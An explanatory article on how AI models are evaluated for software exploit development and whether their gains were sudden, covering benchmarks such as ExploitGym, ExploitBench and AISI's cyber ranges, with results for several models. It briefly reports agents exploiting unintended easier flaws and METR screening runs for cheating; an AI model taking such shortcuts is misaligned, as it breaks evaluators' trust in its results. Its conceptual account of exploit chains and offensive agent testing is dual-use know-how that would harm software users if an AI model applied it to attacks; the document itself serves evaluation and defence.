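# Why AI models' ability to write software exploits seemed to appear suddenly

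## What exploit development is and how AI models are tested on it

Exploit development means turning a known software flaw into an input or program that makes the software do something its owner never allowed, such as running an outsider's code. Criminals and intelligence services do it to break into systems. Security researchers do it too, because a working exploit is the clearest proof that a flaw is dangerous and needs fixing soon. The work has long been slow and specialised, and until recently AI language models were poor at it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model's skill at exploit development worried the company enough that it gave access only to selected organisations. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, called that skill "a step-change over previous frontier models".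 Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and the research group Epoch AI examined the dispute in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Much of the disagreement depends on what each test requires a model to do.

### Discovery, crash and exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone make it do something it should not. NIST, the US standards agency, collects more than a dozen official definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, and most of them describe a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger. An exploit is an input or program that uses such a flaw to gain a concrete unauthorised effect.

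Discovery means finding a flaw in a program, either by reading the code or by feeding the program huge numbers of odd inputs until it malfunctions. Exploit development is the work that comes after. Epoch AI warns against treating the two as the same thing, since an attacker needs both and a model may be much better at one than the other.

Partway through developing an exploit, an attacker produces an input that triggers the flaw on demand. Security researchers call this a proof of concept, and it usually makes the program crash. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) counts producing one among the hardest steps, because the attacker has to locate the bug and understand what triggers it. A crash only stops the program, however. As Cheng and colleagues point out, a proof of concept shows that a bug is reachable, but not whether an attacker could do any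 harm with it. The makers of ExploitGym, a large test of exploit construction, told Epoch AI they estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of its flaws allow an attacker to run code, even with the usual defences switched off.

To turn a crash into an exploit, a developer first turns the uncontrolled fault into a small, dependable power over the running program, called a primitive, such as the ability to read a chosen piece of memory. The developer then uses that primitive to gain a stronger one, and repeats this until the program runs the code they want. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes this process as a ladder on which each rung makes the next one possible. Reproducing a crash mostly requires reading source code, but *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) stresses that exploitation requires precise reasoning about what the program is doing in memory while it runs.

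Each stage depends on the ones before it, so partial success is of little use to an attacker. Someone who has completed every stage except the last still cannot run any code, and a primitive that works only sometimes makes every stage that depends on it unreliable.

### Known flaws, unknown flaws and defences

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. An N-day is one they have disclosed and usually fixed, though many users have not yet installed the fix. The patch gap is the period when a fix exists but machines still lack it, and N-days do a large share of their damage during this period. The fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

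For a long time that comparison was slow enough to protect people who updated promptly. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and that a public exploit for the 2023 flaw known as Citrix Bleed took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

Most tests of exploit development use N-days, largely because they are easy to grade. Two versions of the program exist, one with the flaw and one without, so a tester can run the model's input on both. If only the old version crashes, the model has almost certainly hit the intended bug. However, the model's training data may include a description of an old flaw, or even an exploit for it. Testers can pick flaws that became public after the training data ends, as Xiao and colleagues did with a set of 21 Windows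 flaws from early 2026. They can also compare the model's results on older and newer flaws. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) added 139 more recent vulnerabilities to their *CyberGym* test partly for this purpose and found no strong effect of prior exposure.

Defences matter at least as much as the choice of flaw. Makers of modern software assume that some bugs will get through and try to limit what an attacker can do with them. One common defence randomises where a program keeps its code and data in memory, so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. Another, the sandbox, confines a risky component. In Google's Chrome browser, for example, a sandbox isolates the memory that holds a web page's JavaScript objects, so that a bug there does not give an attacker access to the rest of the program. Each such defence tends to add a stage to the exploit chain. When Wang and colleagues reran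 the ExploitGym tasks that AI models had solved, this time with standard defences on, the models failed at most of them. The number of exploits a model builds with defences off is therefore a poor guide to how many it would build against software as people actually run it.

Crash tests and exploit tests need different builds of the same program. To detect crashes reliably, testers compile the program with sanitizers, which are extra checks that halt it at the first illegal use of memory. The checks also prevent exploitation, because the program stops before an attacker can use the fault, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild hundreds of programs without them.

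### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a program, it has to run commands and see the results, so testers set it up as an agent, a model working in a loop until it finishes or runs out of budget. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop in three parts. At step *t*, the model uses its memory *m*ₜ to write a response containing an action *a*ₜ, usually a single command. The environment executes the action and returns an observation *o*ₜ, such as the contents of a file. The response and observation are then added to the memory, which becomes *m*ₜ₊₁ for the next step.

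The software around the model that makes this possible is called the scaffold, or harness. It supplies the instructions and tools and controls what the model remembers. In the Cybench agent, the memory holds only the original task and the last three rounds of responses and observations, which is very little for a job of several hours. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. Wang and colleagues ran each model in ExploitGym with the scaffold its developer recommends, while Lee and Brumley used the same plain scaffold for every model in their main comparison and tested coaching and a developer's own scaffold in separate experiments.

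Each attempt also has a limit, often a budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is typically a short word or part of a longer one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts everything the model reads and writes, including its intermediate reasoning. The total grows fast because a scaffold commonly resends the accumulated history to the model at each step, and the same text counts again. It can also far exceed the amount of text that a model can take in at one time. In the AISI tests, when the history passes 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary that the model writes, a procedure called compaction. This lets an agent use a budget of 50 million tokens on one puzzle.

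AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the usual reason for limits, which is to keep tests affordable and comparable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10 and its most expensive cost less than $60, but the total adds up because testing involves running many tasks several times each.

Testers can also cap the number of turns, the time or the money, and they disagree about which is fairest. ExploitGym's main results come from attempts limited to two hours. ExploitBench allows 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley argue that a time limit penalises models whose provider is slow that day. They cite ExploitGym, where the number of turns models completed within the two-hour limit varied roughly eightfold. The objection is sound in principle, but that figure overstates the problem. Claude Opus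 4.7, which completed the fewest turns, used 14 minutes on average because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable. Without it, the spread is about two and a half times. A turn cap doesn't equalise effort either, since by Lee and Brumley's own account some models write about three times as much per turn as others.

### One attempt, several attempts and partial credit

The same agent can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, so testers usually run each task several times and have to decide how to combine the results. The commonest score is pass@1, the chance of success on a single attempt. Another is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A much stricter score, pass^*k*, is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent solves a given task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, then

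pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*  and  pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

Anthropic works through the case of an agent that succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Over three attempts its pass^3 is about 42 per cent, and by the other formula its pass@3 is about 98 per cent. The gap is more dramatic for weak agents. One that succeeds only 5 per cent of the time has a 56 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. (On a real set of tasks the rise is usually smaller, because some tasks are beyond the agent altogether and no number of attempts will help.)

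The right score depends on the attacker. Pass@*k* suits an attacker who can retry quietly for a few dollars per attempt. But Cheng and colleagues note that real attacks may allow just one attempt, which makes reliability very important. Published tests differ in how many attempts they allow. ExploitGym allows one per task, ExploitBench combines the best of three runs, and OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, counts a simulated network as beaten if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

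Tests also differ in whether they give credit for unfinished work. All-or-nothing scoring gives 1 for the finished result and 0 for anything less, while partial credit gives something for the stages completed. Cybench, by Zhang and colleagues, offers both. It splits each task into questions that lead up to the final answer, so an agent that gets four out of five right scores 0.8. The questions are also hints, since each one indicates what to look for next, so Cybench reports performance with and without them separately. ExploitBench avoids that problem by checking which of 16 capabilities the agent has demonstrated, without leading it from one to the next.

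### The families of test

Capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs, are the oldest tests and generally the easiest. Each is a self-contained security puzzle that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. Human teams have competed at them for years. In Cybench, Zhang and colleagues use 40 CTFs from four professional-level competitions, on subjects from cryptography to web security. They rate each one's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. (The "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete at a set success rate, is also based on human working time.) AISI's own collection ranges from tasks for people without technical expertise to expert-level tasks. CTFs can be very hard, but each has a solution by design, and most test one skill at a time.

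CyberGym tests whether an agent can reproduce crashes in real software. The agent receives a program's source code and a written description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. Wang and colleagues built the test from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. They can make it harder by withholding the description, so the agent has to find the flaw itself, or easier by adding details of the original crash and then the patch. They cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. A successor, Shi, Rheem and colleagues' *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 flaws and covers discovery, the proof of concept and writing a patch, but like CyberGym it does not require a working exploit.

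Exploit construction starts roughly where crash reproduction ends. In ExploitGym, the agent receives an input that already triggers a flaw and must write an exploit that runs code with privileges the agent should not have. The benchmark's 898 flaws come from ordinary programs (520), the Linux kernel (193) and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome (185). To prove success, the agent must retrieve a freshly generated flag that it can reach only by running such code. A second AI agent then checks the record of the attempt to see whether the exploit used the intended flaw, because agents often find an easier one nearby.

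ExploitBench is narrower and, in most respects, stricter. It tests agents on 41 flaws, all in V8, with the defences on. The agent gets the patch but no input that triggers the flaw, so it has to produce the crash itself before going further. A program grades the results without an AI judge.

Xiao and colleagues combined the two kinds of task in a test on 18 patches for Firefox. In the first stage, a model had to use a patch to produce a crash. In the second, it started from a working crash and had to build an exploit. It had three attempts at each stage, with three million tokens per attempt. They ran Firefox's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, as ExploitGym and ExploitBench do with V8. An "exploit" in any of these tests is therefore an important part of an attack on a browser user, but an attacker may still need several more steps to take control of the user's computer.

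A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines that tests whether an agent can complete a long chain of attack steps. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. The agent may use up to 100 million tokens. AISI reports how many attempts reach the end and how many steps the agent completes on average. Ranges are usually ranked as the hardest tests because of their length, though any one step may well be easier than writing an exploit for a hardened browser engine.

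AISI turned to ranges because it found CTFs too simple and too unlike real networks, with little to represent defenders watching for intruders, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* by AISI researcher Ghanem (2025). The ranges it used to test Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 still had no active defenders, and agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company.

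## The results that looked like a jump, and three meanings of "sudden"

Talk of a jump began with two posts that Anthropic published about a month apart. The first, in March 2026, described a project with Mozilla in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks looking for flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. It found 22, of which Mozilla classed 14 as high-severity. Anthropic's researchers then gave the model the flaws it had reported and told it to write exploits for them. They ran several hundred attempts, spent about $4,000 and got two working exploits. The company concluded that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". It thought this gave defenders the advantage, but doubted that the gap would last long.

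In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (7 April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues turned the experiment into a benchmark and ran Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview, on it. The model produced 181 working exploits and got partial control of the program in 29 more attempts. They wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this, and they credited general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

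The same post describes a second internal test, in which a model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and tries to cause the worst crash it can, on a scale of five tiers. Mythos Preview's predecessor, Opus 4.6, got past the second tier once and never reached the fifth, which is full control over what the program does next. Mythos Preview reached the fifth tier on ten targets. Its success rate was still close to zero, partly because the model has to find an unknown flaw before it can exploit anything.

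### How the Firefox test worked

Anthropic describes the test in the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document it published alongside the model. The model starts with 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, together with inputs that cause them. It works in an isolated environment that contains Firefox's JavaScript engine and software imitating the part of the browser that handles web pages. The environment lacks the browser's sandbox and several other defences. To succeed, the model has to read a secret and copy it to another directory. JavaScript on a web page cannot do that, so success proves that the exploit is running code of the attacker's choosing. Firefox 148 already included Mozilla's fixes for the flaws.

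The model makes five attempts from each category, 250 in all, but it doesn't have to stay with the crash it starts from. Part of the task is to survey the collection, work out which crashes offer a usable primitive and pick one to develop. An attempt scores 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control of the program and 1 for running code.

Mythos Preview produced full exploits in 181 of 250 attempts (72.4 per cent), while Opus 4.6 did so in two (0.8 per cent). But Opus 4.6 made partial progress in some other attempts. *Section 3*, an outside summary that gives the values in the system card's charts, puts the rate of at least partial control at 15.2 per cent for Opus 4.6, 84 per cent for Mythos Preview and 4.4 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

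Luck cannot explain a difference this large. A model that succeeds in 2 of 250 independent attempts very probably has a true success rate below 3 per cent. These attempts were not really independent, because they drew on one set of crashes and almost every successful Mythos Preview run used the same two flaws. That is a good reason for caution in applying the result to other software, but it hardly weakens the finding that one model was far better at this task.

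The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was smaller in other tests. In the experiment on 18 Firefox patches by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview built exploits for eight flaws and Opus 4.6 for one, compared with a ratio of about ninety to one in the first Firefox test. One reason for the smaller ratio is that Xiao and colleagues counted how many different flaws each model could exploit, so exploiting the same flaw repeatedly didn't raise a model's score. Sonnet 4.6 also exploited one flaw, and Opus 4.8, a later model than the other three, exploited two. On CyberGym, which only requires a model to trigger a crash, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview 0.83. Both solved every challenge in the part of Cybench that Anthropic used.

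### A cliff at one company and a staircase at another

The Firefox results come from one company's models. ExploitGym covers models from several companies and gives them a single two-hour attempt at each of 898 real flaws. Wang and colleagues gave each agent the input that triggers the flaw, the program's source code, the compiled program and a short description of the flaw, but not the patch. The agent attacked a copy of the program on a separate machine, which it could reset whenever it liked. The defences were off in the main runs. The filters that Anthropic and OpenAI normally use to block such requests were also off, because Wang and colleagues wanted to measure the most the models could do.

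Wang and colleagues used two AI judges, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Opus 4.6, to check whether each captured flag came from the intended flaw. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 runs, and human reviewers settled the rest. Two of the researchers also labelled 58 runs by hand. The GPT-5.5 judge matched their labels on all 58, and the Opus 4.6 judge matched on 56.

Anthropic ran the experiments on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, using only the Claude judge, and gave Mythos Preview extra instructions that the other models did not get. The Claude judge made two mistakes in the check, both too lenient, so the count for Mythos Preview may be a few too high, though correcting this would not change the ranking.

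| Model | Successes (of 898) | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Flags by any route | Successes repeated with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 65 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 210 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
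| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

The count for Anthropic's models rose about tenfold, from 15 with Opus 4.6 to 157 with Mythos Preview. The count for OpenAI's two models slightly more than doubled, from 54 to 120. Someone who had followed only OpenAI would have seen rapid progress but no comparable jump, even though both companies' models were tested for the same ability, on the same flaws and under nearly the same rules.

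OpenAI's more gradual rise covers only a few models. Wang and colleagues tested no OpenAI model older than GPT-5.4, and there may well have been a sharp jump just before it. There was certainly one in the Linux kernel part of the total, where GPT-5.4 exploited a single flaw and GPT-5.5 exploited 22, more than Mythos Preview did. The size of the rise also depends on how the results are measured. If every captured flag counts, whichever flaw the agent used, Anthropic's rise is about sixfold and OpenAI's about threefold. With defences on, Anthropic's models go from 0 to 45 and OpenAI's from 3 to 21.

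AISI saw a similar pattern in its own tests that spring. GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models.

### Zero Energy

By the end of the year, OpenAI's models had also made a sharp jump. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts that range with The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not build in a route for an attacker to find.

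AISI spent five months on the range. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the simulated target as a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research and has separate networks for office work, management and research. The agent starts on a machine that can reach the company's network but has no account there. Its instructions state only its objective, which is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research network.

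GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed; a twelfth stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest successful run, also by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

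Sampling error cannot explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed, and the two later models, which nearly always succeeded. But twelve successes in twelve attempts do not prove perfect reliability, because an agent that succeeds 78 per cent of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result.

Zero Energy tests network intrusion, which is broader than exploit development. An intruder has to map the network, collect passwords and other credentials, move between machines and remember what worked. This may include writing an exploit, but an agent can also get far by using a badly configured service or a stolen login. The skills do overlap. AISI says the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Still, the success rates alone don't measure how much of the improvement was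 in exploit development.

AISI also listed many caveats. It tested the models with their safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what the public could do with them. The machines ran automated protection software, but there was no human or AI security team to respond to intrusions. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections that worked poorly inside the simulation, and the machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later. The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services.

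The designers also misconfigured the router, Zorz reports, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. This made the range easier than AISI intended, because the models could skip an early stage of the planned attack. GPT-5.6 Sol could probably have skipped that stage too, so the error would not explain why it failed where the others succeeded.

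### Three meanings of "sudden"

People who call these results sudden may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

A **release gap** is a large difference in score between one model and the same developer's next release. Two scores are enough to establish it.

A **trend break** is a departure from the earlier trend in scores over calendar time. Suppose *f*(*t*) is a line fitted to the best scores reached by each date. A model that appears at time *t* with score *S* breaks the trend if *S* − *f*(*t*) is much larger than the usual scatter of earlier models around the line. Showing a trend break requires several earlier models with known dates, and a test on which they scored neither zero nor full marks. Scores may move up once and then continue rising at the old pace, or the pace may increase.

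A **skill discontinuity** is an abrupt change in a model's ability, from almost absent to almost complete, when its training or size increases only slightly. The change is measured against training or size, not calendar time. The best evidence would come from testing a single model's checkpoints (versions saved at successive points in its training) on the same tasks.

All the cases above contain a release gap between at least some pairs of models, but that alone doesn't establish a trend break. The Firefox test had results from only two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and both scored at or near zero for full exploits, which is too little data to fit a useful trend line. Zero Energy is even less useful for identifying a trend, because AISI ran three models on a new range and two of them solved it at the first opportunity. If the range had existed two years earlier, the results would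 have been a long series of failures, without showing whether each new model was getting closer to solving it.

ExploitGym provides a little more evidence. GPT-5.4 was already available when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the right comparison over calendar time is between Mythos Preview's 157 and GPT-5.4's 54, the result from the best existing model by any developer. That is about a threefold rise, compared with a tenfold rise among Anthropic's own models. A threefold rise may still be far above the trend, but more than half of the apparent jump, on a multiplicative scale, was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

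AISI writes that the Zero Energy results show "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". It is comparing two different ranges, one beaten in April and a harder one beaten by November. That is good evidence of fast progress, but it doesn't show whether progress was faster than before. De Zoete's surprise doesn't show that either, since it could equally mean that AISI's expectations were too low.

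Even with a proper trend line, the conclusion can change as more models appear. Anthropic combines results from many benchmarks, most of them unrelated to security, into one index of general capability. In April it reported that the index's trend line bent upward at Mythos Preview, though the size of the bend varied a good deal with the choice of data and method. Several models later, in the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had been "a one-time event" that raised the line without a lasting effect on its slope. In the spring there was no way to tell a one-time rise from a lasting change in slope.

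Release gaps are an even weaker guide to jumps in skill. Anthropic has kept running the Firefox test, and the scores are spread out. If the ability to exploit Firefox were a switch, they would cluster near the bottom and the top. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 produced full exploits in 131 of 250 attempts, or 52.4 per cent, while Mythos 5 reached 221 and Mythos 5.1 reached 245. Opus 4.8 seems to have an intermediate score too. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz places Opus 5's full successes only halfway up from those of Opus 4.8. If that means halfway to Mythos 5, then Opus 4.8 scored somewhere around 16 per cent. The Opus models would then have gone from about 1 per cent to 16 and then 52, which is a fast rise but not a single jump.

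Finished models differ in many ways besides how much training they had, so an intermediate score from one model does not prove that Mythos Preview passed through an intermediate stage during its training. An average score can also hide all-or-nothing performance on individual flaws. A model could score 50 per cent by exploiting half the flaws every time and the other half never. The intermediate scores do rule out the simplest account, in which a model either has the ability or lacks it.

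The overlap between the best two models on ExploitGym is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues found 91 flaws that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited, 56 that only Mythos Preview exploited, and 26 that only GPT-5.5 exploited. If one missing skill had held models back, and both companies had supplied it, we would expect Mythos Preview, the stronger model, to exploit most of the flaws that GPT-5.5 did. It did, but the 26 exceptions are a large share of GPT-5.5's 117 successes. Some of them must be luck, since each model had only one attempt per flaw.

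*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation by Irregular, a security company that tests models before release, reports a sharp overall rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The improvement did not extend to every part of an attacker's work. On evasion, the older model scored 51 per cent and the newer one 52. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

### Why gaps between releases mislead

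The size of a release gap depends partly on how long the developer waits between releases. Suppose a developer's best internal model gains ten percentage points a month on some test. The public sees ten-point steps if the developer releases a model every month, but a sixty-point jump if it waits six months, even though progress inside the company is the same.

Release dates are uneven for reasons that have little to do with progress, and caution about security is now one of them. The newspaper Mathrubhumi reports that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 after delaying public access because of concern about its hacking ability. In August, OpenAI had written of a "potential shift in capabilities" in an unreleased model and noted that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber risk, one level below the top rating of "Critical". Delaying a release widens the gap in ability between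 it and the previous one, because the company keeps improving its models in the meantime.

Publication dates can mislead in the same way. Anthropic published its account of Opus 4.6's two exploits in March and the Mythos Preview results on 7 April, but Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that they had been testing Mythos Preview for the past month. Anthropic therefore had the stronger model at about the time it publicly described the weaker one's difficulties. The few weeks between the two posts don't show how long the improvement took.

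Developers don't release every model they train. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions two internal models, called only Model 1 and Model 2, that it has no plans to release. A developer also trains many experimental versions on the way to each product. If any of these models would have scored halfway between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the Firefox test, the company could have seen gradual improvement where outsiders saw a jump. Outsiders can't check this, and the missing scores aren't necessarily intermediate.

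Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations. For people limited to public models, exploit development improved later and in smaller steps. In the June test by Xiao and colleagues, the best public Claude model, Opus 4.8, exploited two of the 18 Firefox flaws, and only with its safeguards switched off. A capability can exist before most people can use it, so a jump in what the most capable models can do need not be a jump in what public models can do, or the reverse.

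The largest distortion probably comes from treating different kinds of model as successive versions of one model. Anthropic sells Opus and Mythos as separate lines, and the Mythos models are more capable. Opus 4.8 came out seven weeks after Mythos Preview, yet Anthropic (2026) concluded in its system card that it did not advance the frontier beyond the older, restricted model. Opus 5 then fell short of Mythos 5. Anthropic found that it had improved at identifying flaws but was "substantially behind" at exploiting them. In order of release, the published Firefox scores are 0.8 per cent for Opus 4.6, 72.4 for Mythos Preview, 88.4 for Mythos 5, 52.4 for Opus 5 and 98 for Mythos 5.1. The drop to 52.4 occurs where the sequence returns to the Opus line, and the rise from 0.8 to 72.4 also includes a change of line.

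Opus 4.7's result on ExploitGym supports the same point. The model came out after Mythos Preview and scored 7, below Opus 4.6, partly because it often gave up early. The AI news site The Decoder reported that Anthropic had also deliberately scaled back the model's cyber capabilities. A developer can create a gap of almost any size between two models by limiting one and not the other.

Zero Energy may have this problem too. Constantin's article shows OpenAI's launch graphic for GPT-6.2, which came in Astra and Sol versions. The model that failed the range was a Sol, and the two that solved it were Astras. If Astra is the more powerful line, as Mythos is at Anthropic, then some of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is a difference between product lines, and a GPT-6-generation Sol might have scored somewhere in between. AISI's published comparison does not include one.

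Price matters because a developer can often get a higher score by paying for a larger model or a longer run. Wang and colleagues estimate that the average cost per task on ExploitGym was $34.55 for GPT-5.5, $25.43 for GPT-5.4 and $21.76 for Opus 4.6. Some of OpenAI's improvement therefore came with a cost per task about a third higher. They give no cost for Mythos Preview, so it is impossible to say how many exploits each model would have built for the same money, which would matter to an attacker with a fixed budget.

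Time and cost can also show progress that success rates miss. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy every time, but the later model took little more than a third of the time and cost about 40 per cent as much. If AISI had reported only hours and dollars for these two, the results would look like steady improvement. Success rates for the same three models instead jump from zero to 100 per cent and then stay there.

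## How far ahead of the trend the new models were

To test for a trend break, researchers need a scale that covers several years of models. The best-known one rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced it for software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Security researchers have since borrowed the method.

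### Estimating a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. To measure a task's length, METR pays contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times of testers who were checking the task. Because the contractors start without context on the task, METR compares them to new hires rather than to people who already know the code.

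Next, METR runs the model six times on each task, within a token and time limit, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time for a task and *P* is the model's chance of completing it. The values of *h* and *b* are whatever fits the results best. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. The other number, *b*, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

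Suppose *b* is 1, which means that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours has even odds on four-hour tasks, odds of two to one on two-hour tasks and four to one on one-hour tasks. Odds of four to one mean an 80 per cent chance, so the model's 80 per cent horizon is one hour. If *b* were a half, the odds of success would fall more gradually as tasks got longer, and the same model's 80 per cent horizon would be only 15 minutes.

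The last step is to plot leading models' horizons against their release dates. If horizons double every *T* months, they lie on a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic. A model whose horizon is *k* times the line's value is *T* × log₂ *k* months ahead of trend. With a doubling time of six months, a model at four times the trend is a year ahead.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, and agents usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. METR reports that GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

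### METR's estimates for software work

Kwa and colleagues estimate that the 50 per cent horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which would mean ever-faster doubling. Growth has been faster since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80 per cent horizon, calculated from METR's results without Mythos Preview.

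By February 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later. If both figures were exact, the horizon would have been doubling every two months, well before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos Preview. However, the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours, barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, to 66 hours. By Cotra's count, only 19 of METR's software tasks take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

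METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to AISI, including that model shortens the recent doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. METR's software results therefore show no clear break at Mythos Preview, though the tasks may have been too short to reveal one.

METR has since added much longer tasks. It published its newest evidence, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart. With the new tasks included, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but progress is weaker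 where a computer can't check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, for example, its staff considered none of the results useful. Exploit development is among the areas where progress is stronger, because a computer can check whether an exploit works.

Two reanalyses test how far such trends can be trusted. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although people differ a lot and some fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people usually differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. But no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. This makes sense, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number moves the trend line up or down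 without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks are harder than their times indicate, and recent models are further ahead of old ones than the chart shows.

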